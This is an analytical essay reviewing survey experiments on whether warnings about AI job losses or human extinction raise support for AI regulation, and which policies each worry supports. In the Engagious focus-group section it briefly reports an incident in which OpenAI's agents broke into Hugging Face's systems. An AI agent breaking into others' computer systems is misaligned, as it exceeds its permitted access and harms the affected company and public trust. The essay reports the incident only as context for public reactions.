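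### Watching AI do the work

Researchers can let people see AI work instead of describing it to them. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, assessing how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. They offered a bonus for the best work to motivate everyone.

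In the study by Haslberger and colleagues, the ChatGPT users were no more likely to expect to lose their job to a machine or to a person with better technical skills. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. The researchers had predicted that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology.

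Their views on social policy nevertheless moved to the left. They became more supportive of government training programmes and, though the evidence is weaker, of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. Haslberger and colleagues think that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to do well themselves but worried about workers who wouldn't. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers hadn't registered it as a prediction and didn't test it directly.

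The idea that using AI makes people worry about others also doesn't easily explain why the effect appeared mostly in men. Men accounted for the whole increase in support for training. Their support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's fell by about the same amount.

The combination of more support for retraining and less for limits on AI is very discouraging for anyone who wants fear for jobs to produce AI rules. However, the participants weren't typical, because they had all signed up for ChatGPT before most people had tried it and were perhaps more inclined to like it. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was also much better at helping with an email than at doing somebody's job.

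A different demonstration appears to have produced different results. In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript from 2025, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task they did most often at work. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for restricting technology, such as through AI regulation or a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Their brief account doesn't give the effect's size or direction, but they describe the research as a study of threats to people's own jobs, which suggests that support for restrictions rose.

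Gallego and colleagues (2022) found a similar split in an earlier experiment in Spain, which Haslberger and colleagues summarise. Information about the risks of new technology raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. This is the most encouraging result for an alliance between workers and AI safety groups, because a slowdown is the demand they could most easily share.

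The results might differ because AI played a different role in each study. Haslberger's participants used ChatGPT to help with work they still did themselves, and they then expected to benefit. Anelli and colleagues' videos showed AI doing the work without the worker. People may want training for those who can't use AI yet if they see it as a tool, but may want to restrict it if they see it as a replacement.

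This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in country, year and type of participant. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning workers in one occupation to read a forecast, watch a video of AI doing their main task, or do that task with AI's help. If only the video raised support for regulation, campaigners would know to show people what AI can do instead of citing predictions about unemployment.

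### When most people already agree

These experiments might also underestimate the effect of job-loss anxiety because support for intervention was high to begin with. If 64% of people already want politicians to intervene, even a very persuasive message can raise support by at most 36 percentage points.

One way to allow for it is to divide the rise in support by the share of people who could still have been persuaded. If $y_0$ is support without the message and $y_1$ is support with it, and the message turns nobody against the policy, then

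$$\text{persuasion rate} = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{1 - y_0}$$

For the pessimistic speech this is 0.067 divided by 0.36, or about 19%. An effect of 6.7 points therefore means that the speech persuaded nearly one in five of the people it could have persuaded. In Quinnipiac's autumn 2026 poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI. A message that persuaded the same fraction of the remaining 14% would raise support by only 2.6 points. An experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would probably fail to detect an effect that small.

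Worry about job losses, like support for the policy, was already high enough to leave little room for an increase. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A speech about job losses tells these people something they already believe, and the control group has in effect already heard the same message from newspapers. Consistent with this explanation, most of the pessimistic speech's effect on concern about job losses came from people who had started out optimistic.

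There is probably even less room for opinion to shift now. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center. *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (Axios, 2026) reported a poll in which 70% of workers earning under $50,000 a year would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs. Repeating the 2024 experiments today with the same questions might well produce smaller effects, even if job-loss anxiety had become a more important reason for supporting regulation.

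But the ceiling can't explain the petition results. Only 45% of the control group were willing to sign any petition, which left room for an increase, yet the pessimistic speech had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. The ceiling also doesn't fully explain the results on regulation, because the same limit applied to the optimistic speech, which raised support for constraints on big tech by about as much as the pessimistic speech did.

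Asking about a more divisive policy, such as a pause, would avoid much of the problem. An experiment registered for June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, combines several questions on AI regulation into an index, which can pick up changes that a single yes-or-no question would miss. It also records whether people sign up to improve their skills, so it measures behavior as well as opinions.

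### From opinion to action

People can accept that AI threatens jobs without changing their plans. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found this among German tax advisers in their role as employers. Information about automation made them think more of the work in their firms was at risk, but it didn't change their hiring plans.

Managers in another experiment did change their plans. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Videos about job displacement reduced their intention to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a short video. A manager can decide whether a team uses AI, while a voter who signs a petition has little reason to think it will change anything. The effect on what managers do is still likely to be smaller, because refusing to adopt AI when the head office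 insists is harder than intending not to.

Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of the American workforce and concluded that workers' perceived chance of losing their jobs to robots or AI affects both their views on redistribution and their intentions to join a union. Perhaps people who wouldn't sign a general petition about AI would still join a union, because it can bargain with their employer to protect their jobs. That would support McCoy's plan to work through unions, but it wouldn't show that the new members cared about safety testing.

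### What a layoff might change

Losing a job, unlike reading that other people may lose theirs, cuts off a person's income, lasts for weeks or months, and often happens to a whole group of colleagues who can organise together. By comparison, the effects of Battiston and colleagues' speeches had disappeared within about three months.

A layoff takes away more than pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey, supported by Google DeepMind, of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for the money and benefits. A third valued it mainly for its purpose or interest, 23% for the company of other people and 17% for status. One in five said they would stay in their job even if they could leave it for a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. Reading a paragraph in a survey seems unlikely to make anyone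 feel the loss of all that.

People who fear AI will take jobs may not respond by demanding AI regulation. Jacobs notes that earlier waves of automation coincided with rising support for populist right-wing parties, even where the state compensated displaced workers. In the new survey, people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system is "rigged", and this link was strongest among those who worked for reasons other than pay. Someone who thinks the system is rigged might want AI stopped, but might also distrust any regulator the system set up.

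Others may resign themselves to automation rather than resist it. Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job wanted less guaranteed income in return for leaving it. However, Jacobs warns that pessimistic people might both expect automation and ask for less. All these findings are correlations, and most of the people studied still had jobs.

The evidence from 2026 is mainly about fear, because AI doesn't seem to have caused mass layoffs yet. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In June, after a wave of job cuts that companies linked to AI, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*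 (2026). In *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, Brown and Rothschild (2026) reported in October that worry about the job market was rising sharply, even though AI might not be taking jobs yet.

According to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, which is about as high as the actual risk of losing a job for any reason over a similar period. Job postings and layoffs in the more exposed occupations did not support this fear. Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the reason, according to Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. In November, Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* reported that economists at Goldman Sachs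 also saw no wave of AI layoffs so far, but expected AI to displace more workers after 2027.

Whether people *think* AI took a job may matter more for politics than whether it did. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, probably more than actually had. Pollsters could ask whether these people support regulation more than others their age do. The answer would be hard to interpret, since people who already dislike AI will be quicker to blame it for a friend's job loss.

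Anger about AI already shows signs of turning into action, but it isn't clear how much of it is about jobs. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) described spreading public anger over AI-linked layoffs, and suburbs near Philadelphia where residents had put up signs against data centres. According to Cameron's article, voters went against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November. Fear for jobs contributed to the wider opposition to AI, but voters were also worried about electricity and water, and a data centre is something a town can vote on.

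A more convincing study would interview workers before and after their employer announced layoffs. It could then compare workers whose employer blamed AI with workers whose employer blamed falling sales, since both groups would have lost income and status. If only the first group became more supportive of AI regulation, losing work to AI would be the likely reason.

Researchers can try something similar with news, without mass unemployment. In *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, Heinrich, Archer and Witko designed experiments in Britain and the United States around companies that respondents knew from their own region. They expected people's feelings about AI to depend on whether the company laid off workers, even if it was doing well. Reading about a familiar local employer is much closer to experiencing a layoff than reading a forecast for 2060, though it is still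 not the same.

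## What happens when people are warned of extinction

Some critics of AI safety campaigns say talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people.

Participants in three groups read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content more than in tone. The experiments ran in February, May and June 2024. Half of the May participants were British, and all the other participants were American.

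Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment asked for all three ratings. The table shows how many points on the scale the catastrophe headlines moved the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some effects by chance, so they corrected for it. An asterisk marks results that could still be due to chance after the correction.

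| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
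| Impact of present harms if they happened | 1 to 10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more possible. The rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale was 7% of the scale's range, and the June rise on the ten-point scale was about 3% of its range. But five headlines are a mild warning, and by 2024 most participants had probably seen others like them.

Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is also different from fearing one or wanting a law to prevent it. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether participants supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they also measured support for AI policies. The article focuses on distraction and gives no results for these questions. It therefore shows that warnings of catastrophe change what people believe about AI, but leaves open whether they raise support for regulation. The data are public, so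 another researcher could find out.

### Does one worry push out the other?

The only sign of distraction in the table is a fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and in June the rating rose slightly. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, and a fall as large as May's is unlikely.

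There is more evidence of the opposite effect. In February, the catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. The increase was 0.18 points, nearly two-thirds of the increase for existential harm. The June result was in the same direction but too weak to rely on. Perhaps a warning about one danger makes AI seem more dangerous in general. That would fit the evidence that people who worry about one harm from AI usually worry about others too.

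In the University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. A picture caption in the release says that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival, which is more than the ratings show. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, including job losses, than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still fear it more than a likely rise in unemployment.

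The equal impact ratings are odd, because human extinction would be worse than biased software. American voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey did rate existential harms as more damaging. Some of Hoes and Gilardi's participants may have given every serious harm a high score, or imagined something less severe than extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to present harms. Anton Leicht worries about the reverse, and expects attention to jobs to crowd out attention to catastrophic risk. The experiments could also help answer his question, because one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks, but the article's text gives no figures for that comparison. The "present harms" also included bias and misinformation as well as jobs, so a new experiment with headlines only about layoffs would be more useful.

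Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, but the article reports only ratings. Ranking is a stricter test because one worry can move up only if another moves down.

A survey of this kind cannot test Leicht's main argument, which is about competition for news coverage and time in Congress. Participants had enough time to consider every risk on the screen, but a senator with only one AI bill to sponsor has to leave some out. Voters may hold both worries at once even if the two compete for attention in Washington.

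### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warning is the most persuasive, which Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to do. They cite the test alongside their three psychological barriers to fear of extinction. They used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

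This method is called maximum difference scaling. Its simplest scoring rule is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

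Forcing people to choose stops them from calling all 18 messages compelling, as they could in an ordinary survey, but it also makes the scores purely relative. Every question adds a point to one message and takes a point from another, so the points always add up to zero. Some messages would therefore have come first and others would have had negative scores, whether all 18 or none of them would have sent people out to protest.

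The test also had no control group, so it can't show that the jobs messages would make anyone act, or that the extinction messages would put anyone off. It measures which messages people *think* would move them, and people can be wrong about that. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, a researcher describes asking people what sort of climate message would motivate them, and they said gentle and polite ones. But in a test on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and pictures of local floods worked better. Extinction messages might not do better in a similar test, but this result is a good reason to run one.

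Each theme had three messages, so one bad message could also drag down the average. Trippenbach and colleagues found that one mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it. The result for existential risk depends on three messages too, and better-written ones might have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme mattered more than style, which is somewhat reassuring, but 18 short messages can't cover many styles.

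The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That age group would live with the consequences longest, though the test does not show that this was the reason.

A more important qualification is that messages about AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. A weapon that killed millions would also be a catastrophe. The weapons messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that tense world news had raised the scores. Even so, people seem to have been less resistant to messages about mass death than to predictions of extinction.

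A theme's apparent strength can depend on what respondents are asked to do. Inequality did poorly in this test, but in the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, a statement that AI works against the working man and installs a rich and powerful elite was one of the two with the highest net agreement among American voters. People can agree with a statement and still find another more compelling, so a campaign seeking agreement may need a different message from one seeking volunteers.

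### The British trial

Social Change Lab ran a better-designed comparison in March 2026. It was a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and then reported their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay urging AI safety advocates to lead with everyday harms, reports scores on an index that runs up to 100:

| Harm | Score |
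|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The essay gives neither the formula for the index nor the raw differences behind it, so these numbers are less decisive than they look. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers gave the best-performing harm 100 and scaled the others to match. The scores don't mean that 100% of people would act on environmental damage and 14% on extinction.

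How much the ranking matters depends on the size of the raw effects. Suppose zero on the index represents reading nothing about AI, and the scores are proportional to the increase in the share of people willing to act.

| If the environmental text added | The jobs text added | The extinction text added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 percentage points | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 percentage points | 11.6 | 2.8 |

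All three rows would produce the published scores of 100, 58 and 14. The choice of message hardly matters in the top row, but in the bottom row, a campaign that focused on extinction rather than the environment would lose most of its potential supporters.

The index might instead average several measures, each rescaled so that the lowest-scoring harm gets zero and the highest-scoring gets 100. In that case, environmental damage came first on every measure, and extinction beat at least one other harm on at least one measure. Either way, a campaigner choosing what to put on a leaflet should ask for the percentages.

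Social Change Lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors. If the final trial had eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With groups that size, and about a quarter of people signing a petition, a gap of less than about six percentage points between two harms could easily be due to chance. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a flattering outcome afterwards, but it doesn't make the comparison more precise.

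Unlike the American message contest, the trial recorded whether participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and by the end over a quarter had. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment on job losses, only about 3% did. But the petitions, countries and dates all differed, and small changes in how easy it is to sign can greatly affect how many people do. More people may have been ready to act by 2026. The figure of over a quarter also covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show whether reading about one harm produced more signatures than reading about another.

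*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern in public activism. PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching in London takes most of a day. The Pennsylvania residents also had a more immediate goal. They wanted to stop one building near their homes, and they succeeded, whereas the London marchers wanted a worldwide halt to AI development.

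### Why jobs came first in only one test

Jobs came first in the American contest but well behind environmental damage in the British trial. The simplest explanation is that Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test any messages about the environment. If the American test had included three messages about data centres using up water and electricity, jobs might have come second.

Other evidence suggests that environmental messages would have been competitive in the United States. In an online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, messages about AI's harm to the environment increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies of AI-based technology. The experiment measured opinion, whereas Social Change Lab was interested in action, but it makes the British result less surprising.

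The tests also asked people to do different things. People choosing the most compelling of four messages are judging the messages, not deciding how to act. Someone can find the threat to jobs very compelling and still have no idea what to do about it, particularly if they believe, as many people in Seismic's focus groups did, that retraining is their own responsibility. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. Job loss is often immediate and sometimes local, but an office worker can't easily fight it. A proposed data centre is easier to fight because it has a specific site and a planning meeting where people can object.

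The country and the date could also matter. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and the cost of living made American respondents especially sensitive to job loss. The British trial took place five months later. Social Change Lab's researchers noticed that people's written answers expressed more anger about children's safety during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok was most prominent. If one week's news can change people's concerns, a ranking from March 2026 may be out of date by the summer.

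I am therefore cautious about saying whether jobs are the best message. The two tests are compatible if Americans and Britons both care more about the environment than jobs, and more about jobs than extinction. Extinction finished last in both tests. That result deserves some weight because one test was a ranking without a control group and the other was a randomised trial with an unexplained index, so they are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the same way.

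Both organisations have an interest in the subject, though. The Seismic Foundation campaigns for responsible AI, and its message test supports the strategy that its staff recommend. Social Change Lab isn't a campaign group, but its proposal promised consulting for at least two major AI advocacy organisations and briefings for at least five large donors. It also set a target of identifying at least three to five concerns and framings that increase people's intention to act, which gave its researchers some incentive to find messages that work. But advocates for AI safety would probably have preferred to hear that warnings of extinction worked, so that result is hard to attribute to wishful thinking.

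### An hour with Nate Soares

Warnings of extinction appear more persuasive in a few other studies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked more questions.

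Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from broad ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

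Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all about the arguments beforehand.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

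You would expect this pattern if people were responding to arguments they hadn't heard before. The fall among experts comes from two people, so we can conclude very little from it.

This is weak evidence about the public. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour-long talk on something else. People had just listened to a speaker, one of the paper's two authors, who thinks AI may kill everyone, and answering the same questions again may have felt like a request to agree with him. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. About 180 people attended, and only half are in the main analysis. Forty answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high.

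The audience was unusual too. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll of American voters. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose more clearly, from 73% to 85%. People who attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more willing than most to think about extinction. The surveys had no questions about laws or taking action, so campaigners can't learn from them whether the people persuaded at the event would support a pause.

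The event does show that at least some newcomers will take the argument seriously when they have an hour to consider it. Nine of the fifteen participants raised their estimate and none lowered it. Trippenbach and colleagues think much of the population may be incapable of engaging with the argument, and a sample of fifteen people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, isn't enough to refute that.

Wilson got an encouraging result with something much shorter, an article about superintelligence that took about three minutes to read. The article used AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's example of a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell which candidates are honest. After reading it, 52% of people in the small pilot study said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal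 regulation.

This result would be valuable if it held up, because it is the only one of these that links an extinction warning directly to support for regulation. But Wilson's readers reported their own change of mind, and someone who has just read an alarming article can guess the expected answer to "Are you more concerned?" Slightly more people also reported support for regulation than reported greater concern, so some readers must have become more supportive of regulation without becoming much more worried. A proper test would give half the participants an unrelated article and ask everyone the same question about regulation, without mentioning change.

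Cotra's example is also worth testing further because most people can imagine being a child surrounded by adults who want their money, even though almost nobody can imagine a superintelligence. If extinction is hard to think about because people can't relate it to their own experience, a good analogy might solve part of the problem without changing the subject to jobs.

### Who gives the warning

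Most of these tests didn't attribute the warning to anyone. Real warnings come from a friend, a senator or the head of an AI company, and people judge the speaker along with the message. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s on how much people's political opinions depend on trusted members of their own communities, but their comparison of 18 anonymous messages didn't include that influence.

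The few results on messengers don't agree. Brodeur found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message about AI and the environment. But both are strangers with some authority, so switching between them is a small change. The same message from your sister, or from a politician you voted for, could have a very different effect.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that it can matter a lot who gives the warning. Engagious, an American polling firm, played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. In late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but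 conservatives did not.

In the focus groups, only conservatives seemed to doubt the argument that AI is dangerous because AI executives say they are worried. Their doubt is a problem for campaigns that rely on quoting these executives, which is one of the most common ways to argue that the danger is real. People have obvious reasons to doubt an executive who says a product might kill everyone but keeps selling it. It is less clear why only conservatives seemed to do so, and focus groups are too small to settle the question.

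### When something has happened

Between the two rounds of dial tests, the full story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face came out. Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the break-in and tested the new script in August. It reports that the script had a sizeable persuasive effect. People who might have dismissed the future risks as scaremongering now found them plausible, and many were horrified.

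Most of them hadn't heard before of the break-in, which happened on computer systems most voters never see. This may help explain why it had so little effect on national polls that summer.

The August groups also started mentioning films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make AI takeover seem like fiction. But the people in these groups took the danger more seriously after making the connection, perhaps because the script acknowledged that the risk sounded like Hollywood before describing a real event. The films may be a problem only when campaigners have no real example to give.

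Engagious' summary gives no dial scores or group sizes, so it is hard to say how big the effect was. The August script also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked because users didn't think it was happening to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. News coverage changed between the rounds too. The break-in story probably helped, since people reacted to it so strongly, but an experiment that varied only that story would be far more convincing.

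Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the break-in, and only then raising the risk of catastrophe. This order resembles Sherman's side roads, but the groups can't show that starting with jobs works better, because Engagious chose the order before the research began and didn't report testing a script that opened with catastrophe. A story about AI agents attacking a real company did make catastrophe easier for the groups to believe, but Soares could tell that story in his first sentence.

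The earlier experiments are also dated, because they came before the break-in. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about catastrophe in 2024, Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents ranked messages in October 2025, and Social Change Lab ran its trial in March 2026. In all of them, extinction was a prediction with no recent incident to support it. Repeating the tests with the break-in included would show whether extinction still comes last.

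Even a new test would miss the effect of hearing a warning many times. These studies mostly measured people's answers soon after a single exposure, and the effects may fade, as they did for Battiston and colleagues' speeches. In a public argument, which lasts much longer, people hear the same claim from colleagues, news programmes and relatives, and hear others dispute it. Repetition could make extinction seem a normal worry, or make people tired of the subject. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in a week of prominent warnings about AI, but a national poll can't separate the effect of those warnings from that of everything else that had made people uneasy.

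In a better experiment, researchers would send people weekly messages for several months. One group would get warnings about extinction, another would get warnings about jobs, and a third would get ordinary technology news. Half of each group could also hear about the break-in. At the end, the researchers could offer everyone the same petition for a pause and count the signatures by group. This would cost more than a ten-minute survey but much less than a national campaign with the wrong message.

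Making catastrophe believable may also matter less for policy than campaigners expect. In July, the conservatives in Engagious' groups still doubted the warnings about catastrophe, but people already supported all six safety measures in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The break-in story changed what they thought AI might do, but it could not add much to their existing support for these rules.

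## Which policies each worry leads people to support

"AI regulation" can mean a law about dismissing call-centre staff or a law about training new AI models, and someone can support one without caring about the other.

A law requiring employers to give a year's notice before they replace anyone with AI would not stop an AI company from training a far more powerful model during that year. If the country instead paused the training of more powerful models, a bank could still replace half its support staff with existing ones, which already write software and answer customers.

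A policy aimed at one harm can also reduce the other. If layoff rules covered enough of the world's employers, AI companies would earn less and have less to spend on training. A long pause in AI development would protect any work that today's models can't do. But these are side effects, and a government worried about either harm would do better to tackle it directly.

### Eight policies and the harms they address

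The last column of the table describes the evidence that a worry, or the threat behind it, is associated with more support for the policy. "Assumed" means the link is plausible, but polls show at most that the policy is popular.

| Policy | Harm | What it would do | Link to the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Job loss | Help displaced workers into other jobs | Tested, mostly not found |
| Income support | Job loss | Replace some of their lost pay | Tested, mostly not found |
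| Tax on automation | Job loss | Make it dearer to replace people | Some evidence |
| Limits on workplace AI | Job loss | Delay layoffs or reserve tasks for people | Shown |
| Model testing | Catastrophe | Look for dangerous abilities before release | Assumed |
| Licensing | Catastrophe | Let a regulator refuse permission to train or release a model | Assumed |
| Development pause | Catastrophe | Stop work on stronger systems until developers can control them | Shown only for a broad measure of risk |
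| International agreement | Catastrophe | Stop companies from escaping the rules by moving abroad | Assumed |

The weak results for retraining and income support are surprising, because these are the standard responses to unemployment. In Menon and Zhang's study, forecasts of automation raised support for neither. In Haslberger's study, people who used ChatGPT became more supportive of government training, but not more afraid for their own jobs.

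Workers whose jobs AI could affect may not want more income support. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and more supportive of the mainstream right. The paper's explanation is that AI can raise the pay of people it makes more productive, and workers may expect those gains to outweigh the losses. The finding is about exposure to AI rather than fear of it, so it doesn't show what frightened workers want. But it does mean campaigners can't assume that people want a basic income just because AI will change their occupations.

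Taxes on automation have somewhat better evidence, from Battiston and colleagues' speeches and Anelli and colleagues' videos.

People who worry that AI will take jobs may support policies other than AI regulation, a distinction commentators often miss. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported a poll of just over 2,500 working-class American voters, 73% of whom worried that AI would lead to job losses. The voters supported government action to prevent mass unemployment, which could mean the government hiring people itself. The article suggested that the findings could help politicians who want to regulate the AI industry vigorously.

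### When people want limits on AI at work

The evidence is stronger for rules about how employers use AI. Sacchi and Buzzelli's 11-country survey, SCOaPP-11, presented scenarios in which workplace AI had different effects on jobs and profits. It ran between 2024 and 2025, well before the Hugging Face break-in. The survey also covered ageing, climate change and war, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Grand challenges and public opinion* (2024), so it wasn't designed around fear of AI.

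Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms any extra profit. Respondents seem to have weighed the harm against the benefits, and to have tolerated job losses more when somebody gained, even if it was the employer. Perhaps they assumed that a profitable firm would eventually hire again. The result is surprising because one might expect layoffs that enrich shareholders, the kind McCoy and the union leaders attack, to make people angrier than layoffs that benefit nobody.

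Demand for strict rules fell when new jobs appeared, which fits Sacchi and Buzzelli's conclusion that the public cares about who gains and who loses. The result on profits fits it less well, because a layoff that raises profits makes the distribution more unequal.

People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum. Radical-right voters reacted to the effects on jobs as much as anyone. A coalition for workplace rules could therefore be politically broad. It might also shrink quickly if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed, while people who fear losing control of AI would still have the same reasons to worry.

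Unions don't necessarily want less AI at work. Esther Lynch called for a European directive on its use, but she also said that AI could and should make work safer and more efficient, according to ETUC. A law that achieved this would satisfy her without slowing AI down.

### Jobs against ethics

In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) tested whether people would ban an AI system because it threatens jobs or only because it behaves unethically. Each of 932 people in Germany, Britain, Chile, China and India saw five pairs of algorithms in 2019 and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied at random in seven ways, including the risk of unemployment for people like the respondent, whether they created jobs, and how they treated personal data.

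The table shows by how many percentage points each feature changed an algorithm's probability of being the one people banned. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

| Feature | Germany | Britain | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment risk | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
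| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.

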